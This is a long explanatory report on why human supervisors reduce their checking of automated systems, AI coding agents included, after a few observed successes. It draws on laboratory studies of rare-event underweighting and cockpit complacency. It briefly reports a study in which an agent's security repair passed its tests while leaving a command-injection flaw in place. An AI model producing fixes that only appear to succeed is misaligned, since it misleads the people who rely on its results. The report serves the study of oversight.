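# How a few observed successes lead people to withdraw supervision from automated systems

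## What supervising an automated system involves, and how it is withdrawn

Many people now supervise machines. A driver watches the road while the car steers, a plant operator watches the instruments of a process that computers control, and a programmer reads code from an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files). Each is responsible for noticing and correcting the system's failures. Supervisors tend to check less once a system has worked well a few times. That is often sensible, since checking takes time and some systems need little of it. But a short run of successes looks much the same whether a system fails fairly rarely or very rarely, so people can start checking less before they have had much chance to see what goes wrong.

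### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later divided the job into six functions: planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from the experience. People who come to trust a system may go on planning and programming as before, but they cut supervision in the narrower sense of watching a system, reviewing its output or approving its actions, with the power to intervene.

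Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how Sheridan's scheme fits AI coding agents. They observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. Much of the scheme applied, but the developers treated the review of finished work as a separate stage, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring. They also added a stage called "Wait", in which the agent runs while the developer does something else. The timing of a check matters because a developer who watches an agent can stop a harmful command before it does damage, whereas reviewing the result afterwards only allows repair, and a driver has no such review stage to rely on.

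In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, including the job of watching the automation. People do this job badly. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Automation also takes away practice, so an operator who used to run the plant by hand loses fine timing and may make the process oscillate when taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest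 investment in operator training.

### Failures that show and failures that do not

A system's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a single task, action or mile. The supervisor never sees this number directly, only a record of tasks, some of which visibly went wrong. The record can understate the failure rate because some failures give no sign.

A silent failure gives no outward sign, so only someone who looks for it will find it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind, software repairs that pass the usual tests but still contain a security flaw. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built a command from an outside user's text and then ran it, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent added a check on the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The repaired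 program passed its tests because they used only harmless text. A developer relying on the test results would have counted the repair as a success.

Industrial plants had the same difficulty long before AI agents. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, keeping the readings normal until nobody can bring the fault under control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people were given programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty work when a failed check revealed it, but they often missed silent defects and remained confident.

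### Twenty tasks without a failure

Suppose that a system fails on average once in 200 tasks, and that failures are independent of one another. The chance that a single task goes well is 0.995, so the chance that 20 in a row go well is 0.995 to the power 20, or about 0.90. If 100 supervisors each watch 20 tasks, about 90 of them will see no failures.

Each of these 90 people has correctly observed a clean record, meaning a run of tasks in which they saw no failure. The group as a whole has watched 2,000 tasks containing about ten failures, which is enough to show that the system is far from perfect. But only about ten people saw those failures. Unless the supervisors share their observations, the other 90 can judge the system only from their own experience.

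That experience tells them little. Had the system been ten times safer, failing once in 2,000 tasks, about 99 of the 100 supervisors would have seen 20 clean tasks, against 90 with the actual system. Nearly everyone has the same experience either way. (How high a failure rate a longer record can rule out is a question of confidence bounds, the statistical limits on what a record leaves possible.)

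If the 90 now stop checking and each gives the system another 200 tasks, each has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.995^200) of at least one failure. So about 57 of the 90 will have at least one failure that nobody is looking for.

Silent failures make the early record look even better. Suppose the supervisors' checks have a catch rate (the share of real failures that a check detects) of 50 percent. Then about 95 of the 100 supervisors will have a clean record after their 20 tasks, although the system fails as often as before. About five of those 95 will have missed a failure.

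### Four ways of withdrawing supervision

People can respond to a clean record by watching the system less, approving its actions without reading them, letting it do more without approval, or removing the supervisor. When someone has to decide on such a change, they have an occasion to ask what evidence supports it, which is missing when supervision declines gradually.

People may watch a system less by choice or without deciding to. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues would read the agent's output for a bit, leave to do something else, then come back and stop the agent if things looked badly off. Another did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran. Some developers deliberately watched less for a reason unrelated to past success. In online discussions that the researchers analysed, they said that a carefully written plan let them leave the agent alone.

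Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described both routes. One user examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew that the checking had slipped and called it a problem of discipline. A third said that they might not notice the lapse on busy days. Several noticed only when an output turned out to be wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve people's recollections of their own habits cannot show how common each route is, and the interviews probably undercount unnoticed lapses, since people cannot report lapses they never noticed.

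People can stop supervising without deciding to, by approving actions without reading them. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one action by an AI agent before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows such a prompt by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accept 93 percent of the prompts. This rate does not by itself prove inattention, because a careful reader would also accept nearly all the prompts if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless. More direct evidence comes from the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which some users described approving commands without examining them.

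Part of the explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal because it has been repeated. A person still approves every action, so a manager who counted approvals would notice no change. Plant managers who faced this problem made operators keep a log so that they would attend to the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

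Withdrawing supervision by widening a system's permissions always involves a decision, because someone has to change a setting, but that decision may be minor compared with its effects. Anthropic notes that many users who approve actions by hand set up blanket rules for convenience, such as letting the agent run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A person may write such a rule to get rid of one tedious prompt about a harmless command, but the rule also covers commands that delete files, which the agent may not have tried yet.

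Users of Claude Code who approve every action automatically can still be supervising it. Approval is only one method of supervision, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out, and a user can also interrupt the agent while it works. Users who follow the work closely can still step in, even though they no longer have the chance to refuse each action in advance. If they leave the room, they can do neither, at least until the work comes back for review.

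Removing the supervisor takes an explicit decision, which an organisation often makes without consulting the supervisor. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with human monitors in the front seats. Seven months later it began to offer rides without them, at first in "a few" of the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The case shows that a company may remove supervisors without first seeing a spotless record. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal regulator in about eight months of service, mostly before the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The count doesn't show who caused the crashes or how serious they were, so we can't tell from it whether Tesla acted too early.

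### When less checking is complacency

Not all of this is complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, sets three conditions for the term. A person must be monitoring an automated system, they must monitor it less often than some standard or optimal level, and performance must visibly suffer as a result, usually because they miss a malfunction or react to it late. A relaxed attitude or a drop in checking is not enough by itself.

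Setting the standard is most of the difficulty, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Dropping checks can be reasonable in one job and complacent in another. Suppose again that a system fails once in 200 tasks, and that a check takes one minute and finds every failure. If a missed failure takes an hour to repair, skipping the check adds an average of 60/200, or 0.3 minutes, of repair work per task. This is less than the minute the check takes, so the supervisor can reasonably drop it. If a missed failure takes ten hours to repair, the average rises to three minutes per task and the supervisor should keep checking. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned roughly like this. One would not use an AI's output directly for high-value work but accepted it readily when little was at stake. In practice, the supervisor doesn't know the failure rate and has to estimate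 it from the record or some other source of evidence.

Checking too much is also an error. In a 1997 analysis of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. People can also lose most of a system's benefit by redoing its work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

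Requiring a visible effect before calling supervisors complacent avoids blaming those who have merely become more efficient, but it delays the diagnosis when failures are rare. A supervisor who stops checking a system that fails once in 200 tasks will wait, on average, 200 tasks for the first failure, and longer for the first one that anybody notices. Not checking is as risky throughout that time as on the day of the failure, but there is no bad result yet to show it.

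## How people judge a rare risk from a short run of successes

People can learn about a risk in two ways. In a decision from description, they are told the odds, as when a medicine leaflet gives the rate of a side effect. In a decision from experience, they estimate the odds from what has happened so far. Supervisors mostly decide from experience, and psychologists have found that people who do so tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

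People who know the same figures can still disagree about a rare risk. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent who reads that figure may worry far more about the risk than a doctor who also knows the figure but has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure.

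### Reading the odds and sampling them

Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons. Each press showed a random outcome from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play once for money.

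One of the six problems resembles a decision about whether to check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (3.2 points). Of those who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled. In all six problems, the two groups' choices differed in the direction expected if samplers neglected the rare outcome. The average difference was 36 percentage points, although one of the six differences was not statistically significant. Each group's percentage comes from only 25 students, and a point was worth two US cents, but other researchers have since found the same gap in many experiments.

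The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses over both buttons, or about seven for each. As a result, 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

People may stop sampling early because it takes time or because they can't hold many outcomes in memory. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, add that small samples make a choice look easier than it is. Suppose a person can choose between 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of 32. The gamble's average is only 0.2 points higher. Someone who tries each option seven times, and gets nothing from the gamble, sees the certain option ahead by 3 points, 15 times the real difference.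 Similarly, a supervisor who has checked seven tasks and found no problems has seen only the time and effort that checking takes.

Stopping after a few observations often works well enough. When Hertwig and Pleskac simulated 1,000 random pairs of gambles, seven draws from each option were enough to identify the better one 81 percent of the time. But the probabilities in those gambles were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the choices depended on a very rare outcome, as the decision whether to supervise a reliable system does.

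### Paying for a check that usually finds nothing

Supervisors repeatedly choose whether to check, and they experience the result each time. Ido Erev, one of the researchers behind the button experiment, describes a closer parallel in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. The experiment comes from *From Anomalies to Forecasts* by Erev, Ert and colleagues. People chose 25 times between losing 1 shekel for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They read the odds at the start and saw the result of each choice from the sixth onward. They took the gamble 49 percent of the time before seeing any results and 65 percent of the time after five trials with results.

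For a supervisor, the certain loss stands for making a check, and the loss of 20 stands for a failure that the check would have prevented. At first, about half the people accept the certain loss. After a few mostly harmless outcomes, only about a third do, although the odds have not changed.

Skipping the check did not increase people's average loss, because a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 averages out to a loss of 1, the same as checking. So this experiment shows that experience changes what people do, but not that it makes them do worse. If a failure meant losing 40, skipping the check would lose 2 on average and would be a mistake.

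Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, tested a case in which checking was the better choice on average. They had 48 people each choose 100 times between "Check" and "Continue", without telling them the payoffs. Continuing earned 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 points otherwise. Checking deducted 1 point but prevented the large loss, so it usually earned 1 point and otherwise lost 1. On average, checking earned 0.8 points and continuing earned 0.7. Both options took the same number of clicks, and after every choice people saw how many points each would have earned or lost.

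In the first trial 71 percent of people checked, in the second 54 percent, and in the third 23 percent. The average over all 100 trials was 41 percent. By the third trial each person had seen only two outcomes, and the chance that both were harmless was 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Most people had therefore seen two trials in which checking lost a point and had no benefit.

When Roth and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that checking usually brought a small gain but occasionally a large loss, people checked about 64 percent of the time, even though checking now lost them points on average. They had therefore not simply come to dislike checking. They were influenced most by how often checking turned out to be the better choice, rather than by its average payoff.

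In a further experiment with 40 people, checking was worthwhile on average but never the best choice in hindsight. Cutting the cost of checking by 80 percent raised the checking rate only from 18 to 27 percent. A small bonus for each check increased the average value of checking by the same amount as the cost cut, but raised the rate to 60 percent. With the bonus, checking became the best choice in hindsight in three out of four trials. Regularly rewarding people for reviewing may therefore do more to keep them reviewing than giving them faster tools.

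### Why rare failures carry so little weight

Researchers have proposed three explanations: people see or recall too few cases, they give recent outcomes too much weight, and they underweight rare events even when they have seen them. All three can operate at once.

If a system fails once in 20 tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in five tasks is 0.95 to the power 5, or about 0.77, so more than three-quarters of people who judge it by five tasks will have seen nothing to worry them. Erev points out that most samples of up to 13 tasks contain no failure. For a system that fails once in 200 tasks, the limit is 138 tasks.

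A sample can also be small because the person remembers only part of a longer record. Roth and colleagues predicted their results with a model in which a person recalls between one and nine past trials at random and picks whichever option did better in them. Checking looks better if those trials include even one large loss; otherwise, continuing does. Five remembered trials will contain no large loss 59 percent of the time (0.9^5), however many trials the person has been through. The model predicted a checking rate of 34 percent, not far from the 41 percent they observed, although it did not predict people's initial readiness to check. On this account, a supervisor who has seen several failures over the years can still behave as if they had seen none.

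The evidence that people give more weight to recent outcomes is mixed. In the button-pressing study by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent. Such an effect would reduce the influence of a rare failure, which usually happened a while ago. But Hertwig and Pleskac note that one later team found only mixed evidence of the effect and another could not reproduce it. Erev also reports a pattern that simple recency can't explain. When people chose repeatedly, a rare and extreme outcome had its weakest influence three trials later and its strongest 11 to 16 trials later.

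### Is it only sampling error?

Researchers have disagreed most about the claim that people underweight rare events even after seeing them. The claim conflicts with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that decisions from experience need a separate theory.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the students had mostly responded sensibly to unrepresentative samples. In one of the problems, the better option was a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points. If 100 people sample it eight times each, about 82 will see only zeros. As far as they know, the option always gives zero, so turning it down doesn't mean they are underweighting a rare event. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies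 each student had seen, most choices agreed with prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97, and prospect theory applied to those estimates predicted 63 percent of choices.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested whether the gap would remain without sampling error. Their 121 students chose between a small prize that they would probably win and a larger one that they would probably not, such as a 10 percent chance of $40. The researchers first adjusted the small prize until each student found the two options about equally attractive. Some students then read the odds again, while others opened two boxes of 100 balls and looked at every ball, with pencil and paper to keep count.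 The second group saw the large prize exactly as often as it occurred, but 38 percent chose it, compared with 56 percent of those who read the odds. One weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they had used written odds when adjusting the small prize for both groups.

Their other experiment is closer to supervision. In each of 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15 percent chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. All saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses, and they saw each loss whether or not they had taken the risk. They took it 74 percent of the time. In the last 50 rounds, they also had to estimate the chance of a loss. Their estimates averaged 27 percent, yet they took the risk 80 percent of the time. At 27 percent, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so by their own estimates they should have taken the certain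 loss. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports the same experiment and two others that found a similar mismatch. People can apparently overestimate a risk when asked about it and still act as though it were small. Asking supervisors how often a system fails will therefore tell a manager little about whether they are still careful.

Each side seems to be right about a different task. Fox and Hadar can explain most of what people do when they sample freely and then choose once. Barron and Ursino cite work by Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell that found strong underweighting only when people chose repeatedly, as supervisors do. For a system that fails once in 200 tasks, though, sampling error alone can explain why most new supervisors relax, because they have not seen a failure. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because sharing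 records of failures among supervisors would correct the sampling error but may not keep them checking if people also underweight failures they know about.

### Warnings and safe experience

A written warning turns a decision from experience partly back into one from description. Its effect depends on when people get it. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, let people choose 100 times between a certain 10 cents and a gamble that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning about the loss before they began. Others read it after 50 choices, with a note that the risk had been there all along. In the version where everyone saw the results of both options, the two groups had the same information by the halfway point. Yet in the second half the people with the late warning took the gamble 80 percent of the time,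 against 53 percent for those with the early one. (The researchers left out the few people who had seen the $15 loss.)

The gamble had the higher average payoff, at about 11.5 cents, so the late group did not choose badly in terms of money. But when Barron and colleagues described both options in full to new participants and asked them to commit to 100 plays, they chose the gamble only about a quarter of the time. The early warning kept people's choices closer to the ones people make when they consider the whole risk in advance.

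Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. Barron and colleagues note that after US regulators added their strongest warning to the stomach drug cisapride, use fell by 17 percent among first-time users but rose by 2 percent among repeat users. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how badly they needed the drug. Vincent Conzola's dissertation, *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes a "familiarity effect" that researchers have found across many products, in which people who feel familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read or obey its warnings. How familiar they feel is only weakly related to how much they have used it.

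A warning that a system sometimes fails will probably help most if supervisors read it before they start deciding what to check. Its effect may still fade, since the people who faced the 1-in-20 loss had read the odds and still moved towards the gamble. Giving the warning early also seems to help only when people have decisions to make. When Barron and colleagues had people only watch outcomes for the first 50 rounds, those who had read the warning at the start were not significantly more cautious afterwards than those who read it later. A warning given in a training session where nobody has to decide anything may therefore work no better than one given later.

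### What lotteries leave out

Unlike wins in a lottery with fixed odds, an automated system's successes are partly evidence of its ability, and a supervisor can often see how it did the work as well as whether it succeeded. A clean record may therefore be more persuasive than a run of luck. Barron and Yechiam cite an experiment by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer, who concluded that people expect a streak to continue when it reflects human performance but to reverse when it comes from a device such as a roulette wheel. If supervisors see a system as a skilled performer, each success could raise their trust in it, and they could relax faster than lottery experiments suggest. Some of that extra trust may be justified, but these experiments do not address the statistical question of how much a clean record should count for.

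Participants in these experiments also risked small sums of their own money, whereas a supervisor may have to answer for harm to other people. That responsibility could make supervisors more careful, but none of these studies tested it. There is some evidence that people sample more when the stakes are higher. Hertwig and Pleskac report that people typically took 9 to 19 draws before choosing, but 33 in an experiment with payoffs about ten times as large. Even 33 tasks are too few to reveal most rare failures. A system that fails on average once in 200 tasks has about an 85 percent chance of completing 33 without a failure.

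The largest difference is in what people see. Roth and colleagues showed participants what a check would have found even when they had skipped it, and they acknowledge that people outside the laboratory often don't find this out. Barron and colleagues came closer to reproducing a silent failure in a version of their experiment that hid any $15 loss until the end, so the gamble seemed to pay 13 cents every time. People who had read the warning at the start took the gamble in 46 percent of the later rounds, compared with 71 percent for people who read it halfway through. A warning can therefore influence people even when nothing they see supports it, at least over 100 quick choices.

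People who relax too early can correct themselves if they can see failures. In the experiments with full results, someone who stopped checking would eventually see a large loss and could start checking again. When failures are silent, a supervisor who stops checking no longer finds the failures that would give them a reason to resume.

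## Industrial and cockpit automation: attention, trust and missed failures

In the experiments on choice, people decided each time whether to check. Pilots and plant operators check mostly by looking at instruments, often while doing something else, so they can check less without deciding to. Psychologists study this by giving people a simulated cockpit or plant, making the automation fail now and then, and counting how many failures the participants catch.

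### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. An earlier report on part of this work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the set-up for 24 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred in a window, while at the same time pumping fuel between tanks to hold a set level and supervising an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

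Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually the automation detected the shift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key before the pointer went back by itself. These failures were silent, because a person who had not been looking at the gauge got no sign that they had missed anything.

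For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5 percent) for half of this group and nine of every 16 (56 percent) for the other half. For everyone else, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel.

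The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but after about 20 minutes people with variable automation were catching more failures. On average they caught 82 percent, against 33 percent for people with constant automation. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the researchers switched the automation off, leaving every fault to the supervisor. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

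People whose system missed seven faults in 16 did about as badly as people whose system missed two, which suggests that they weren't simply relaxing because the automation worked well. Parasuraman and colleagues instead borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that people form when they first meet it and that every similar encounter reinforces. On their account, people whose automation had constant reliability made up their minds about it early and then stopped looking for new information. The experiment was small, though, and could easily have missed a real difference between the two levels of reliability.

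### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, but people missed failures when they also had other work to do.

This result is the main evidence for explaining complacency in terms of attention. A person with three jobs has to divide their attention, and the joystick and fuel tasks need it constantly, because the target drifts off as soon as nobody is steering. The gauges seem to need none. If attention moves from the gauges to the manual tasks, the person still looks busy and competent, and may feel so too.

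If people with constant automation had moved their attention to the joystick and fuel tasks, as this explanation holds, they should have done those tasks better than the variable group, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. Perhaps the extra attention brought little benefit, or the experiment was too small to show it. The explanation would be stronger if the researchers had also recorded where people looked.

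Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Relieving supervisors of their other tasks might overcome it, but organisations often automate a task so that its supervisor can do something else.

### When the automation almost never fails

Even the better system in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. People were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

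*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the system was more reliable or the displays took more thought to read. Participants also trusted the system more when it was more reliable.

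Reliability may have led people to trust the system, and trust may have led them to stop monitoring it. But trust and monitoring could also have changed together without one causing the other. For instance, people who supervise a highly reliable system get less practice at recognising a failure, whether or not they trust it.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, missing something it should have flagged and raising a false alarm. Only 34 percent of people caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm.

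When an automated system misses a problem, the display still looks normal, so the supervisor finds the miss only by searching. A false alarm is easier to notice because it draws attention to itself. If supervisors catch 34 percent of misses, misses will seem about a third as common as they are.

However, people do not always look less at the more reliable machine. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, which were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly among the three. They detected about the same share of failures on each display, and did worse on all of them when the workload was high. As in the other experiment, misses were harder to detect than false alarms, and people overlooked them about two and a half times as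 often.

The participants could compare a good system with a poor one, yet they did not shift their attention towards the poor one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervisors constantly adjust their checking to a system's record. It fits better with the finding that workload matters, and with Langer's idea that people settle into a routine. But even the best of the three displays failed one time in 20, so the experiment does not show what people would do if one display appeared never to fail.

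### Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Operators of industrial plants can often choose to switch the automation off and do the job themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray, psychologists at the University of Illinois, studied this choice with a simulated plant that pasteurised juice. Participants could run the plant manually or assign parts of it to three automatic controllers. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability to control the plant.

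*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that operators' trust rose over the early trials, while the plant was running normally, and fell when the researchers introduced a fault. The effects of a fault were spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. An operator's trust therefore depended on the recent past as well as on what the plant was currently doing, and a single good trial did not restore it.

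Operators decided whether to use the automation by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. For example, an operator who rated their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 would tend to take over if they rated their own skill at 8, and to leave the controller on if they rated it at 4. Lee built a statistical model that predicted the use of each controller from trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation, depending on the controller, and also described operators' choices in a further experiment with different faults.

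The model achieves those figures partly because it includes each person's preference for or against automatic control. Some operators favoured it, and Lee found that these preferences matched their general attitudes to automation. A supervisor's existing attitude may therefore matter more than their first few successes with a system.

The comparison with self-confidence also suggests a second way for operators to become dependent on automation. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work. If they notice this and become less sure of themselves, they will probably use the automation more, even if they trust it no more than before.

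An operator can leave a controller on and still watch it closely. In a fourth experiment, Lee recorded what information operators looked at and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. People worry that early success raises trust and that operators then look less often. The experiments come close to showing this sequence, but they established the links separately, and with an artificial plant where nobody could get hurt.

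Bonnie Muir and Moray used a similar plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). They found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. With a few exceptions, trust changed little with experience, so the steady rise that Lee and Moray saw may not be general.

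Muir and Moray also proposed an order in which trust develops. They found that it began with faith, a belief that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not seen yet, followed by dependability and then predictability, meaning that the machine behaves consistently. If they were right, people first trust a machine beyond the evidence and only later base their trust on what it does.

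Other researchers could not reproduce the original order of the stages of trust. Jieun Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in 2021 and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT, a group that keeps a database of replications, records the attempt as failed. Two further experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study, did not find the original order either. These failures don't overturn the simpler finding that people use automation more when they trust it, for which Lee's experiments are separate evidence.

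### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Before the experiments with variable reliability, Thackray and Touchstone of the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for complacency and found very little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours to spot pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on the same path. Half of them had a computer aid that announced such pairs but missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

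Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The first time the aid failed, students using it took 28 seconds on average to find the conflict, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. By the end of the session, the gap had shrunk to about two seconds and was no longer significant.

The first delay came after the aid had announced only a few conflicts. But every student then found the conflict, so by the second test they had all seen the aid fail. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people supervise a system they have never caught in a mistake.

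The task also differed from the flight simulation in ways that should have helped the students monitor the computer. They didn't have to steer or pump fuel, and their other job, spotting missing altitude figures, kept their eyes on the same screen. The researchers had told them that backing up the computer was an important part of their task, whereas Parasuraman's participants were told to focus on something else. Thackray and Touchstone thought their students were unusually motivated, and warned against applying the result to long work with systems that rarely fail. Their result and Parasuraman's are compatible if complacency depends on having other tasks that compete for attention.

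In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki, Moray raised the more basic objection that missing a failure does not prove someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, researchers have to know how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

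In the flight simulation, each gauge fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, roughly what the constant group managed. To catch 82 percent, as the variable group did, they would have to glance about every 12 seconds, or 50 times in ten minutes instead of 20. These estimates assume regular glances and instant recognition.

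For people whose automation missed two faults in ten minutes, the 30 extra looks would catch about one more fault. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is and how the extra looks affect the joystick and fuel tasks. The instructions that Parasuraman and colleagues describe set no penalty for a missed fault and gave priority to the other tasks, so a participant who looked every 30 seconds may have been doing exactly what the researchers had asked.

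*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns penalties to the different ways of dividing attention in the flight simulation and works out the best pattern of looking, which was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. They therefore fell short of a standard, which answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection.

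But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency from repeated success should have made it less efficient. The paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance. A plausible alternative is that they were slow to learn how to watch the system, perhaps because they saw few failures. If so, the remedy would be more practice at finding failures, and telling people to be more careful might do very little.

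Other researchers avoided the problem by choosing tasks with an obvious standard. In experiments published in 2008, Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and a colleague had people use an automatic aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to open to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure checking directly by counting the readings that people skipped, without waiting for a missed failure. People often accepted a diagnosis without opening all the necessary readings. However, verifying everything is a demanding standard, and skipping a reading that is very unlikely to matter may be sensible.

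Eye tracking shows where people look, which detection rates cannot, but it also has a limit, because a record of glances alone does not establish how often people should have looked. The laboratory evidence suggests that people often miss failures when they have other work, and that they are more likely to miss them when failures are rare. Most of the experiments did not specify how serious different mistakes would be, so it is unclear how much of this is complacency and how much is a reasonable division of attention or a lack of practice.

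### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

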